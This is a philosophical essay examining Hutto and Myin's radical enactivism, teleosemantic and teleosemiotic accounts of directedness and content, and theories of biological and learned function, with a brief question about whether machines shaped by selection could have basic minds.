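# Radical enactivism, selection history and the possibility of basic minds in machines

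## Minds without content

Radical enactivism is a theory of mind that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They hold that the simplest minds deal with things in the world without representing them, and that most of what human beings do and experience works in the same way. On this view, perceiving is something a whole organism does in its surroundings, and it can succeed without anything inside the organism describing those surroundings. Hutto and Myin use the mind's history, above all natural selection, to explain why such a mind is directed at one thing rather than another. This explanation may also apply to machines, since some of them have a history in which certain variants survived because of what they did.

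Most cognitive scientists would explain how a frog catches a fly roughly as follows. The frog's visual system uses light from the fly to form an inner state that represents a fly, or at least a small dark moving thing, at a certain place, and that state guides the tongue. If the frog snaps at a rolling pellet, the state has misrepresented the pellet as food. Hutto and Myin would leave representation out of the explanation. On their account, the frog's eyes, nerves and muscles form a circuit in which small dark moving things set off a well-aimed snap, and frogs have this circuit because ancestors that snapped in this way got fed. As Thompson (2018) explains in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin's second book on the theory, the frog targets the fly but does not represent it under any description. Both accounts allow for plenty of nervous activity between eye and tongue, but they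 differ over whether any of it can be accurate or inaccurate.

Hutto and Myin's female cricket is a better example of steering, the hard part that the second account may seem to skip. *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it* (Neumann, 2023) reports the example. The female finds a mate by following his song. Her auditory system matches the tone and rhythm of her own species' song, so she does not have to identify the singer first and then work out a route. As she moves, the sound at her ears changes, and that change steers what she does next. Because her body fits the song in this way, she does not need an inner map.

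### Directedness and content

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a mind, or its activity, is directed at something, as in a frog's snap at a fly, a walker's fear of a dog, or a belief about the weather. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (2018) says that cognitive science assumes, almost without dispute, that whatever has intentionality also represents. Hutto and Myin reject this assumption, and their position depends heavily on how they define representation.

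A state or an act has content if it takes the world to be a certain way when the world might not be that way. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, borrow a test from the philosopher Tim Crane, on which a state with content has a correctness condition, meaning a condition under which it represents correctly. The belief that the milk is in the fridge is correct if the milk is there and incorrect if somebody has drunk it, whether or not the believer ever opens the door. An animal's snap of the tongue can fail too, by missing or by bringing in something inedible, but Hutto and Myin see no reason to add that it was also false. They call this kind of directedness, which has a target but no correctness condition, ur-intentionality.

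Thompson thinks this definition concedes too much. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study the structure of experience, have long used "content" for the way an object appears to an agent, including its relevance in light of the agent's skills and needs. In this usage, content does not require representation, and calling the frog's intentionality contentless makes no sense. This complaint is partly about terminology, and Hutto and Myin can keep their definition as long as they use it consistently. But Thompson is right that a question remains, because Hutto and Myin argue mostly that the frog does not describe the fly, and even if that is true, the fly may still appear to the frog in some particular way.

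### The Hard Problem of Content

The argument for denying content to the frog starts from the notion of information. The number of rings in a tree stump varies with the age of the tree, so a forester can learn the age by counting the rings. Hutto and Myin call this relation information as covariance. One state of affairs carries information about another if the two vary together by law, or reliably enough. Such covariance is common in nature. Smoke covaries with fire, and activity in a frog's eye covaries with what passes in front of it.

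But one thing can covary with another without representing anything as being so. If the tree laid down no ring in a drought year, a forester who counted the rings would get its age wrong, but the mistake would be the forester's, because the stump doesn't represent the tree as being any particular age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* includes tree rings among the cases in which talk of information reflects how people use an object rather than any property of the object itself. Covariance also runs in both directions, as Miłkowski (2015) observes in *The Hard Problem of Content*. The tree's age covaries with its rings just as the rings covary with the age, yet nobody would say that the age represents the rings.

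Paul Grice drew a contrast in 1957 that illustrates the same gap between correlation and content, and Scarantino and Piccinini take it up in *Information without Truth*. "Those spots mean measles" is true only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has miscounted and it is not. Content can be mistaken in the same way, which a bare correlation cannot.

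From here Hutto and Myin build what they call the Hard Problem of Content. It is easiest to assess when laid out in steps:

1. Naturalists, who want to explain the mind as part of the natural world, may appeal only to things whose scientific standing is secure.
2. Covariance is secure in this way.
3. Covariance is not content.
4. So naturalists who believe in content have to find another source for it.

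Neumann reports that Hutto and Myin jokingly call the restriction in the first step the Muggle constraint, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* presents the result as a dilemma. Theorists can keep to covariance, which is respectable but cannot account for truth and falsity, or they can use a richer notion of information, on which signals already have content about the world, and so assume what they set out to explain.

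The four steps show that content needs a source besides covariance, not that animals lack content. Miłkowski replies that the leading naturalists have thought so for decades. Fred Dretske, for example, added function. A state of the visual system may have the function of indicating some feature of a scene, much as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left. When the system malfunctions, the state still has that function but fails to perform it, and this failure is misrepresentation. Functions are an ordinary part of biology, and Miłkowski concludes that the problem has been solved, at least in principle, several times.

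In an online summary of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin agree that biological functions bring norms with them, so that an animal's response can go well or badly, but they deny that these are norms of truth. Their reason, taken from Jerry Fodor, is that selection favours frogs that catch more flies, whether a frog's inner state represents a fly or a small dark moving dot. Selection therefore cannot settle which of the two the state represents. They also see nothing left for a representation to explain once the function has explained why the frog snaps. The case against content in animals depends on this reasoning, which is less secure than the point about covariance, which Miłkowski fully concedes. A defender of content can answer that a state whose content is vague between "fly" and "dot" still has content.

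### Where content comes from

Some philosophers go further than Hutto and Myin and hold that cognition never involves content. Myin and van den Herik (2020), in *A twofold tale of one mind*, reject that view because some cognitive activities, such as making a judgment, can be true or false. Miłkowski points out that a philosopher who denied that anything is ever true or false could not consistently assert that denial as true. Hutto and Myin therefore divide cognition into two kinds. Basic minds are directed at things but have no content, and they do not depend on language or other public symbols. Content arises when creatures with basic minds take up social practices in which they make claims and hold one another to them.

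Radical enactivists explain the origin of content in two stages. Creatures with basic minds can already attend to what others attend to, copy them, and learn from being corrected. Shared symbols, and norms for using them, then develop from these abilities. The account avoids circularity by holding that basic minds can be directed at things without having content. Learning a practice takes cognition, and cognition is directed at things, so if all directedness involved content, content would have to exist before the practices that are supposed to produce it.

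Myin and van den Herik argue that making claims is special because people can talk about their own talk. People ask whether a statement is true, and they correct a child who says that the cat is on the mat when it is beside the mat. In doing so they hold themselves to a standard that goes beyond success in the task at hand. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but the only standard for these calls is whether the monkeys get away. Myin and van den Herik describe such calls as specific to a predator without specifying one. Similarly, rain in Hatfield leaves the soil there wet, and the wet soil is specific to the rain, but only somebody who judges that it is raining in Hatfield has specified anything. If a monkey gave the snake call at the sight of a garden hose, a human observer could say that it had made a false statement, but Myin and van den Herik reply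 that this description adds nothing to an explanation of what the monkeys do.

Basic activity can be flexible and highly skilled, so "basic" does not mean "simple" or "automatic". Adults who speak fluently spend much of their time in it. Myin and van den Herik give the example of a trained designer whose absent-minded doodles have no content. If somebody asks her what an Eames chair looks like and she sketches a different chair, however, she has made a mistake about the world. Her hand may move in much the same way in both cases. On this account, content belongs to an activity in its setting, and no separate layer of the brain contains it.

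Neumann objects that content appears before language. Her evidence includes an experiment that Barr and colleagues published in 2014, with infants aged 6, 12 and 18 months. Infants prefer to look at a new picture over a familiar one, but only while they remember the familiar one. The two younger groups showed the preference only when tested immediately, and the oldest group had lost it after a week. When the experimenters paired the pictures with a puppet demonstration, which infants remember for longer, and made some changes to the procedure, the preference lasted a day in the younger groups and a week in the oldest. Neumann infers that infants store experiences according to how the experiences are related, that they must therefore store them *as* something, and that this is content. The experiment supports the claim about storage, but the inference from this to content is much weaker, because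 one memory can revive another without the infant taking anything to be true that could be false.

Another objection is that Hutto and Myin treat rival theories of content unfairly. Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, finds it surprising that they demand so much of these theories and say so little about how language acquires content. Miłkowski goes further and accuses them of a double standard. He argues that nobody has a complete naturalistic account of truth for English sentences either, so if we may assume that some sentences are true, we may also assume that some perceptual states are accurate. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is insoluble only for people who use only resources such as covariance and biological function, whereas they can also draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences of social life.

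This answers the charge of inconsistency but creates another problem. If naturalists may use whatever a good science uses, then they can arguably use perceptual psychology, whose models of early vision, as Miłkowski notes, treat visual states as accurate or inaccurate. Thompson concludes that Hutto and Myin have offered "a proposal for an account" of content rather than the account itself, which seems fair. Their view of basic minds is less damaged, because selection could explain how an animal's activity comes to be directed at something even if some animals also have content.

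### A theory about organisms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three main kinds of enactivism. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch began the movement with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and those who develop their ideas ground the mind in how living things produce and maintain themselves. Hutto and Myin call this autopoietic enactivism, a label that Thompson rejects. Sensorimotor enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë introduced, explains perception by practical knowledge of how sensory stimulation changes as the perceiver moves. Radical enactivism mostly removes claims from these two views. Hutto and Myin drop both the appeal to practical knowledge and the claim that every organism makes sense of its world, and they explain cognition by an organism's past interactions and present surroundings.

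The theory still refers to organisms, and Hutto and colleagues say that the activity of living beings is the right model for understanding minds. But the effects of a frog's earlier snaps explain what its snap is directed at. Being alive matters here because frogs that eat survive and breed. Some readers already apply the theory beyond living things. Neumann accepts the behaviour of the robot Herbert as cognition without content. Herbert, built in the style of the engineer Rodney Brooks, collected empty soda cans from offices and had no inner model of them. But a stone has no inner model either, so the absence of one cannot be what makes Herbert's movements directed at cans. Herbert also had no ancestors, and its builders chose its responses. A machine whose responses came from many rounds of variation and retention would be more like the frog. If a history of selection makes a mind directed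 at things, does it matter whether that history is biological?

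## How selection is said to make a mind directed at things

Hutto and Myin took from teleosemantics the idea that a history of selection can direct a mind at something. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what mental states represent by the functions of those states, or of the mechanisms that make and use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most proponents hold that a mechanism's function is whatever its predecessors did that led selection to favour them. Hutto and Myin think teleosemantics is the best theory naturalists have, and they keep most of it.

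### Producers and consumers

Hutto and Myin modify the version that Ruth Millikan first published in 1984. Millikan begins with functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and breed by pumping it, and a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function. But a heart doesn't represent anything, so a representation must need more than a function. Millikan adds two mechanisms, which she calls a producer and a consumer. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, call them a sender and a receiver. The producer makes a signal, the consumer responds to it, and selection has shaped the two together so that the signals suit the responses.

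In the honeybee's waggle dance, the dancing bee is the producer and the workers that watch her are the consumers. The form of the dance varies with the location of the food, and the workers fly to the corresponding place. To work out what a dance represents, Millikan starts from the workers' response. On some past occasions, flying off in response to a dance helped the colony, and so helped to preserve the arrangement, because there was food where the workers went. A dance is therefore true if there is food at the corresponding place and false otherwise. David Papineau, another founder of teleosemantics, reasons in the same way about monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when that response would help them to survive.

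On this theory, a signal's truth condition depends on what its consumers need, and that condition may differ from whatever usually accompanies the signal. Hutto and Myin's case against content, by contrast, begins with covariance. Smoke covaries with fire but can't be false, since nothing produces smoke for others to use as a sign. Bees do produce dances for other bees to use, so a dance can be false. It can also be true by luck, if a confused dancer happens to indicate a place where there is food. Mann and Pain conclude that the Hard Problem of Content does not apply to Millikan's theory. She uses functions to define a different relation between signal and world, rather than adding a function to a correlation.

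### The frog and the fly

In the frog, the producer and the consumer are parts of one animal. The visual system produces nervous activity that varies with the position of a small moving thing, and the system that controls the tongue uses this activity to aim. Ancestral frogs with this arrangement left more offspring because they often caught food this way, which required food to be where the tongue went. On Millikan's theory, then, the frog's signal is true when there is food at the corresponding place, and false when there is only a shadow or a lead pellet.

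Fodor's objection, that selection can't settle whether the frog's signal represents a fly or a small dark dot, applies to this interpretation too. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things within reach were mostly flies, which were food, so a frog that snapped at small dark moving things was mostly snapping at flies and at food. *On Ur-intentionality* (Soutif and Márquez, 2021) explains the objection in terms of substitution. If two descriptions reliably apply to the same things, an explanation by selection stays true when one description replaces the other. But the choice of description affects whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. It has if its signal represents a fly, but not if the signal represents a small dark moving thing, because a pellet is one.

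In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) replies that the two descriptions are not equally good. Once the frog flicks its tongue, the fly's food value helps produce the next generation of frogs, but its darkness plays no part. Explanations by selection are about what causes success, not what merely accompanies it, and this rules out "small dark speck". Millikan admits that the argument doesn't decide between a fly, something nourishing and some particular protein, and she doubts that any principle could. She regards this as ordinary vagueness in one signal that doesn't spread to the rest of the animal's mind.

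Her reply works only if we look at what the tongue's movement achieved. Darkness and smallness matter earlier in the process, because the frog's eye responds to them, and a frog whose eye ignored them would have starved. Karen Neander starts from the signal's producer and so arrives at a content closer to "small, dark and moving". Peter Schulte, whose argument Soutif and Márquez adopt, adds that the most successful scientific explanations of frogs' feeding mention these visible properties and not nutritional value. Goode and Griffiths, whom Hutto and Myin cite, treat the descriptions as complementary, which suggests a content that includes all of them. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing solutions works and offers another. Defenders of teleosemantics agree that the frog's signal has a content, but not on what it is.

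### What Hutto and Myin change

Hutto and Myin accept the history and the mechanism. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* they grant that an inner state like the frog's may well be reliably caused by certain features of the world, tend to produce certain effects, and have been favoured by selection for doing both. They deny that these properties give the state content. Such a state has the function of guiding the frog's response to things of a certain kind. It doesn't follow that it also has the function of describing them, and without a description there is nothing to be true or false.

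The resulting theory is teleosemiotics, which Hutto, in *Truly Enactive Emotion*, describes as teleosemantics "without the semantic gloss". The frog is still sensitive to the kind of thing its ancestors ate, and flies are still the target of its snap. The snap can still fail, by not doing what earlier snaps did to keep the circuit in existence. Hutto and Myin need this possibility of failure because, as they acknowledge, without some norm their account would describe "mere behavior or dispositions", and ur-intentionality would be only a tendency to snap. They drop only the claim that a frog that snaps at a pellet has got something wrong about the world. Soutif and Márquez explain that a creature can't be mistaken about the world if it doesn't take the world to be a certain way.

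Hutto worked towards this view over about a decade. In 2006 Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that functions due to selection pick out a real relation between an organism's structures and particular things in the world, but that this relation also occurs where nothing represents anything. Thompson credits him with the central idea of teleosemiotics, though not with the name. In his 2008 book *Folk Psychological Narratives*, Hutto proposed a forerunner called biosemiotics, which holds that organisms are sensitive to certain triggers because this sensitivity helped their ancestors. In *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life* (2011), he presented a modified teleosemantics as a close relative of Thompson's enactivism, although Thompson rejects the selectionist biology behind it. In *Truly Enactive Emotion* he applied it to Jesse Prinz's theory of the emotions, which holds that fear represents danger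 because evolution or learning has "set up" a bodily reaction "to be set off" by danger. Hutto kept this account of how the reaction is set up and triggered but dropped the claim that it represents danger.

The 2013 book used teleosemiotics mainly to attack theories of content. In 2015 Hutto and Glenda Satne used ur-intentionality more constructively, as the starting point for an account of how content arose. Hutto and Myin developed this use in *Evolving Enactivism* in 2017.

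Their argument for leaving content out has three premises:

1. A history of selection explains why the frog snaps at flies and why its snaps tend to succeed.
2. This history supplies norms, because a snap can fail to do what earlier snaps did, but they are not norms of truth or accuracy.
3. Once we have explained the snap and its success or failure in this way, content has nothing left to explain.

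If all three are true, the frog's snap is directed at flies and we have no reason to think that it has content.

### What selection explains

Millikan would accept the premise about selection, but selection explains why there are frogs with this circuit, not how any particular snap happens. The nerves and muscles explain that. Hutto and Myin point out that content fixed by evolutionary history can't be among the causes of what a frog does now. They add that this is acceptable as long as content is meant to explain why the frog has the response, not how the response works. The same restriction applies to the targets in their own account, because flies that other frogs ate long ago do not move this frog's tongue. The snap depends on the current correspondence between activity in the frog and the position of the fly, which Hutto and Myin also accept.

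Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, doubt that an account built for frogs will work for more flexible animals. A rabbit nibbling a carrot is also ready to bolt for its hole, and a rustle in the bushes can make the hole matter more than the carrot. They understand ur-intentionality as a set of tendencies to respond to particular targets. They object that even thermostats have such tendencies, and that a list of them leaves out the rabbit's readiness for several things at once and its concern for its own situation. But they allow that the two accounts are compatible. Selection could have favoured rabbits that weigh food against danger, just as it favoured frogs that snap. The objection is damaging if Hutto and Myin think of a basic mind as a set of separate triggers, but the appeal to selection doesn't require them to think of it that way.

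### Success and truth

Mann and Pain argue against the premise that biological norms are never norms of truth. They say the frog's signal is true or false in a straightforward sense, because the world has to be a certain way for the signal to match it. Whether the world is that way helps explain whether the frog gets fed. They invite anyone who finds this account inadequate to say what is missing, and complain that most critics haven't done so.

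John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that eats butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, so the birds have evolved a yellow detector that stops them from attacking. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the detector, although most of the striped butterflies are edible. Haugeland denies that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Every healthy member of the species reacts this way, and he thinks biology provides no standard by which a whole species could be wrong. By contrast, a person who believes that a striped butterfly is yellow is wrong however many other people agree.

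Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never rules out that the human standard itself comes from functions, perhaps ones produced by learning or culture. Millikan's model also suggests a more direct answer. Holding back helped ancestral birds when the butterfly was poisonous, so the signal that stops an attack is true only of poisonous butterflies, and the entire species is wrong about the edible striped ones. Haugeland's example counts against a theory that identifies a signal's content with whatever triggers it in healthy animals, but Millikan's theory doesn't do that.

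Hutto and Myin also make the stronger demand that a state with content must represent its object under one description rather than another. Mann and Pain give the example of Fred, who is not much affected when he reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when the grocer then tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local eccentric, has died. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so Fred's two beliefs are true under the same condition, yet they affect him differently. Many philosophers infer that content must include a way of presenting the object as well as a truth condition. If so, Fodor's argument defeats teleosemantics, because selection does not distinguish between descriptions of the same thing.

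Mann and Pain reject the inference. Following Millikan, they say that Fred has two mental structures for keeping track of one man. One is linked to the name "Twain" and to *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other to the name "Clemens" and a familiar face. Fred doesn't know that both track the same man. His two beliefs have the same content but involve different structures, which explains why only one of them upsets him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that teleological theories generally aim to explain what a state refers to, not how the state presents it. This is a good reply, especially since Hutto and Myin often define content simply by correctness conditions, which need not include a description.

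However, the reply answers only part of Fodor's objection. "Twain" and "Clemens" always pick out the same man, but "food" and "small dark moving thing" do not always pick out the same objects, since a rolling pellet fits only the second description. A theory only about truth conditions must still say whether the frog's signal is true of the pellet. To settle that, Mann and Pain have to rely on Millikan's point about which properties caused past success.

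Mann and Pain also worry that the whole dispute may be verbal. Both sides agree about the frog's eye, its tongue, its selection history and the difference between a good snap and a bad one, but Millikan calls the frog's signal true or false and Hutto and Myin do not. Mann and Pain think that only the demand for descriptions makes the disagreement more than verbal. Hutto and Myin can give another reason, since they hold that truth belongs to practices in which people answer to standards beyond success in what they are doing, and the only standard that applies to the frog is whether it gets fed.

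But even in the frog, failing to get food is different from the kind of failure that Millikan calls falsity. A frog goes hungry if its tongue is too slow to catch a real fly or if it snaps accurately at a pellet. Soutif and Márquez argue that teleosemiotics has no good account of specifically perceptual errors. Their best evidence comes from a perceptual illusion. Frogs and toads sometimes flick their tongues at an object much too big to eat when it moves fast at a distance of up to a metre, and researchers usually conclude that the animal has misjudged how far away the object is. No part of the animal has broken down, and saying that the snap failed to provide food is not very informative.

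A defender of teleosemiotics can say, more specifically, that the circuit between eye and tongue is useful only when activity in the visual system corresponds to the size and distance of the thing in front of the frog, and that this correspondence fails in the illusion. This locates the error in perception. But Millikan's truth condition is also a correspondence that a response needs in order to succeed and that can fail to hold. Hutto and Myin can therefore match her explanation here, but they do so by adopting all of it except the word "true".

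### The song of a young bird

In the comments on Hutto and Myin's online summary, Myin and the neuroscientist Eric Thomson discussed whether content explains anything. Thomson described how some young birds learn to sing by listening to an adult tutor. A young bird may then go for months without singing. Its first songs are poor, like a baby's babbling, but over time they come to match the tutor's. A bird that can't hear itself never achieves this match. Thomson concluded that the bird has stored a template of the tutor's song and corrects its own song by comparing the two. The template must be specific, because the bird ends up with this song and not some other, and Thomson called what is specific about it content.

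Another reader asked whether the bird had stored anything more than a tendency to move in certain ways. Thomson answered that the template is mostly sensory. Some neurons in a region the bird needs for learning respond when researchers play the tutor's song, even when the bird is not singing. They acquire this response during the listening period, long before the bird can sing well.

Myin accepted that hearing the tutor changes the bird's brain, and that the changed brain affects later learning. He also accepted that the changes correspond to features of the tutor's song, but he denied that they are about the song. He called this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. He argued that describing changes in the connections between neurons as stored information adds nothing to the explanation. He also thought it didn't matter whether the changes were sensory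 or motor. Thomson replied that systematic covariation *is* information, and that a structure that covaries in this way, has a function and guides behaviour is a representation in the same sense as a map of New York.

The comparison between song and template does not show that Thomson is right. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting, and the setting is neither true nor false. The template may likewise be a standard for the bird's singing without describing anything. If the young bird sings a wrong note, the note fails to match the template, but we need not call the template inaccurate.

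A harder case for Myin would be a bird that misheard its tutor. Suppose that noise near the nest masked part of the song, and that the young bird went on to match its template perfectly. It would still sing the wrong song, because the template did not match the tutor's song. The template would then be both a standard for the bird's singing and something that had itself failed to meet a standard. Myin could say that the brain changes had the function of corresponding to the tutor's song and did not do so. That would be a complete explanation, but it would again involve a structure that has the function of matching something, fails to match it, and misleads the animal that uses it. Thomson would call this inaccuracy, and the label seems to add nothing to Myin's explanation.

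So the birdsong case gives little support to the premise that content has nothing left to explain. Hutto and Myin say that we can fully explain such abilities without mentioning content, and they may be right. But if a defender of content uses the word to mean the correspondence and function that appear in that explanation, Hutto and Myin have not shown that they can do without content. They then have to rely on their other claim, that accuracy in the full sense requires the standards of people who make claims, and the birdsong case does not test that claim.

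### How the fly appears to the frog

Evan Thompson's complaint about the word "content" left open whether the fly appears to the frog in some particular way. Philosophers call the way a thing appears to somebody its mode of presentation. Thompson uses the term for an aspect of the thing that stands out to an agent with certain abilities, as a fly might stand out to a hungry frog as something to catch. Such an aspect belongs to the relation between the frog and its surroundings and is not an inner picture. Thompson finds no argument in *Evolving Enactivism* against modes of presentation that represent nothing.

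Hutto and Myin's best reply is that they never ruled out experiencing things under aspects. In their summary of the book, they say that things may look or feel a certain way to a creature, but that this does not amount to representational content. Thompson also says that such aspects lack the kind of correctness conditions that representations have. The two sides are therefore closer than the review suggests.

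They still disagree about how much teleosemiotics explains. Hutto and Myin accept Fodor's point that selection works the same way however we describe the fly. If that is right, selection alone can't explain why the fly appears to the frog in one way rather than another. The explanation would also have to include the frog's present senses, skills and needs. Teleosemiotics might then explain which things a frog is directed at but leave out much of what its directedness is like.

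This omission seems to matter in an example from Soutif and Márquez. A dog called Fido usually chases a cat called Tabby, but one day he chases her twin, Tibby, up a tree. It is natural to say that Fido took Tibby for Tabby, which describes how the cat appeared to him. Hutto and Myin could answer that Fido's history with Tabby set up a response that her twin also sets off, and that he need not take the cat to be any particular cat. That explains the chase well enough, but it leaves open whether Tibby looked familiar to Fido. To settle that, Hutto and Myin would need their account of experience as well as their account of targets.

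### Which target?

Hutto and Myin say that the worries about teleosemantics "vanish entirely" once basic minds have targets that they do not describe. Kiverstein and Rietveld report a similar claim from Hutto and Satne. If the theory only has to explain the frog's tendency to respond, it doesn't matter that an open-ended list of things can trigger the response. A reader who commented on Hutto and Myin's summary predicted that the indeterminacy would recur as a problem for ur-intentionality.

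If the frog is directed at the insect and not at a description of it, we don't have to choose between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing", because all three describe the same insect. But we still have to decide whether pellets are among the frog's targets. If they are, a frog that swallows one hasn't failed. Hutto and Myin can't accept this, because they need the possibility of failure to distinguish directedness from a mere tendency.

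They can avoid it by distinguishing what triggers the snap from what the snap is for. Any number of things may trigger it, including pellets. The targets have to be fewer, and the obvious way to pick them out is Millikan's. Flies fed ancestral frogs, pellets did not, and the circuit exists because of that feeding. Without this distinction, Hutto's claim in *Truly Enactive Emotion* that teleosemiotics explains "determinate" directedness would be hard to reconcile with an open-ended list of triggers.

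If Hutto and Myin adopt Millikan's answer, their account becomes vague in the same way. The target could be flies, edible insects or nourishment, and selection history may not settle which. This need not worry them, since a state can have a target that is not precisely defined. But Millikan can say the same of a state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Fodor's frog makes it hard to say which content the signal has, but does not show that it has none. The indeterminacy of function is therefore a poor reason to prefer teleosemiotics to teleosemantics, because both theories face it and can tolerate it. Both also have to appeal to selection history to distinguish flies from pellets, since the frog snaps at either.

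## Functions that come from history

A history of selection can distinguish flies from pellets only if it gives the frog's snap a function. Not every history gives a thing a function, since even a pebble has a history. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what the history must contain, and Hutto and Myin face the same question because they draw on the theory. The answer affects which things besides evolved organisms could have the right kind of history.

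### Pumping and thumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but the heart's function is to pump. We can't work this out just by watching what hearts do, because a healthy heart does both. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article on the subject with re-orienting the whole debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Wright's 1976 formula, on which the function of X is Z if and only if:

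1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Pumping blood is a function of the heart because the heart makes blood circulate, and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Hearts also make noise, but this is not a function, since hearts would exist even if they were silent. Philosophers call functions like pumping etiological because they help explain how a thing came to exist or persist.

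The formula has two well-known faults. A stopped heart no longer pumps, so by the first condition pumping is no longer its function, and we can't say that the heart is failing to perform it. The second condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The current runs through him because he is holding on, and he is holding on because the current runs through him, but conducting electricity isn't the function of his grip. The grip satisfies the formula because an effect only has to keep its own cause going, regardless of how the cause arose or what might have been there instead. Wright conceded this and later required the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect.

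### Millikan's copies

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, looks to earlier things of the same kind. Roughly, an item has what she calls a proper function, F, if:

1. the item originated as a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items,
2. those earlier items actually did F, partly because of the properties that the item has copied from them, and
3. the item exists because they did F.

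A newborn's heart copies the structure of its ancestors' hearts through genes, and it exists because hearts with that structure pumped blood. Those hearts also made a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help spread the genes. Because the definition concerns what earlier hearts did, even a diseased heart keeps its function. An item can have a function even if its ancestors rarely performed it successfully. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. Attracting a mate is still the display's function if the display exists because of the occasions when it worked.

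Millikan's account differs from Wright's more than it seems to. Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" means that X is there because things like X did Z in the past. Millikan objects that he never explains how what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now. Her account avoids this problem because it explains a heart's presence by the pumping that other hearts did before it existed.

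Hearts vary in their inherited structure. Selection keeps the genes behind the better structures because hearts of that kind circulate blood well enough for their owners to survive and breed. Resemblance without copying isn't enough to give something a proper function. Driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and Millikan accepts that an exact double of a person, assembled by accident, would have no proper functions.

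She allows one route to a function without copying. A mechanism that has a proper function may perform it by producing something new, and the new thing then has a derived function. Human infants, for example, seem to have an evolved mechanism for keeping track of people by their faces. When an infant learns a new face, its ability to recognise that face has the function of tracking that person, whom none of its ancestors ever met. But a derived function is only as specific as the function of the mechanism that produced it. Classical conditioning picks up regularities of almost any kind, so evolution gives an association learned this way only the function of tracking something useful. If learned responses have more specific functions, those functions probably have to come from learning itself.

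### Learning within a lifetime

In Dretske's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an inner state represents a condition if it was recruited to indicate that condition and to cause a certain movement. Suppose that a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state of its visual system already covaries with the light, and through conditioning this state comes to cause pressing. The links between inner states and movements vary, and the rat keeps the link between this state and pressing because pressing brings food when the state indicates that the light is on.

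A problem about bacteria led Dretske to learning. Some marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. An experimenter with a bar magnet can draw them up into water containing oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, they have misled the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Selection favoured them for doing both, much as it favoured frogs that snapped at flies and at small dark moving things.

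In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature can represent the distant thing, rather than the nearby cue, only if it can learn new ways of detecting that thing. Such a creature has no fixed list of cues that its inner state could be indicating instead. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the animal dies. By 1988 Dretske had stopped requiring learning for content in general, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour. His idea that learning can give inner states functions doesn't depend on that requirement, and a radical enactivist could accept it while denying that the states represent anything.

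Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, complains that Dretske never clearly defined recruitment or identified a mechanism for it. Garson's own first example is trial-and-error learning. An animal can run, jump or pull a lever, but only pulling the lever produces food, so the animal comes to pull it more often. Pulling the lever then has a function that may have no precedent in the animal's evolution. Millikan agrees, because she thinks each pull is a copy of earlier ones. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the animal keeps one disposition over others. If so, nothing is copied, and the pull has no direct function in Millikan's sense.

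### Retention without copying

Synapses, the connections between neurons, are a clearer case of retention, since they don't reproduce in any obvious sense. Garson describes 1960s experiments on kittens. Most of the relevant neurons in a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters cover one eye from birth, then over the next few months most of these neurons come to respond only to the open eye, and they don't recover when the cover comes off. Disuse can't be the whole explanation, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps neurons that respond to both. The researchers inferred that synapses serving the open eye displace those serving the covered one. The synapses on a neuron vary in how active they are, and the neuron keeps the more active ones because they carry signals from the open eye while competing synapses carry none.

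Philosophers accept that natural selection creates functions because this explains how a function differs from a lucky accident, why a trait exists, and how a trait can malfunction. Garson argues that the synapse's history also creates a function, because it explains the same three things. The synapse is there because it carried visual signals, and it may later fail to carry them. He therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population, meaning that the activity helped the trait get copied more than its rivals or outlast them.

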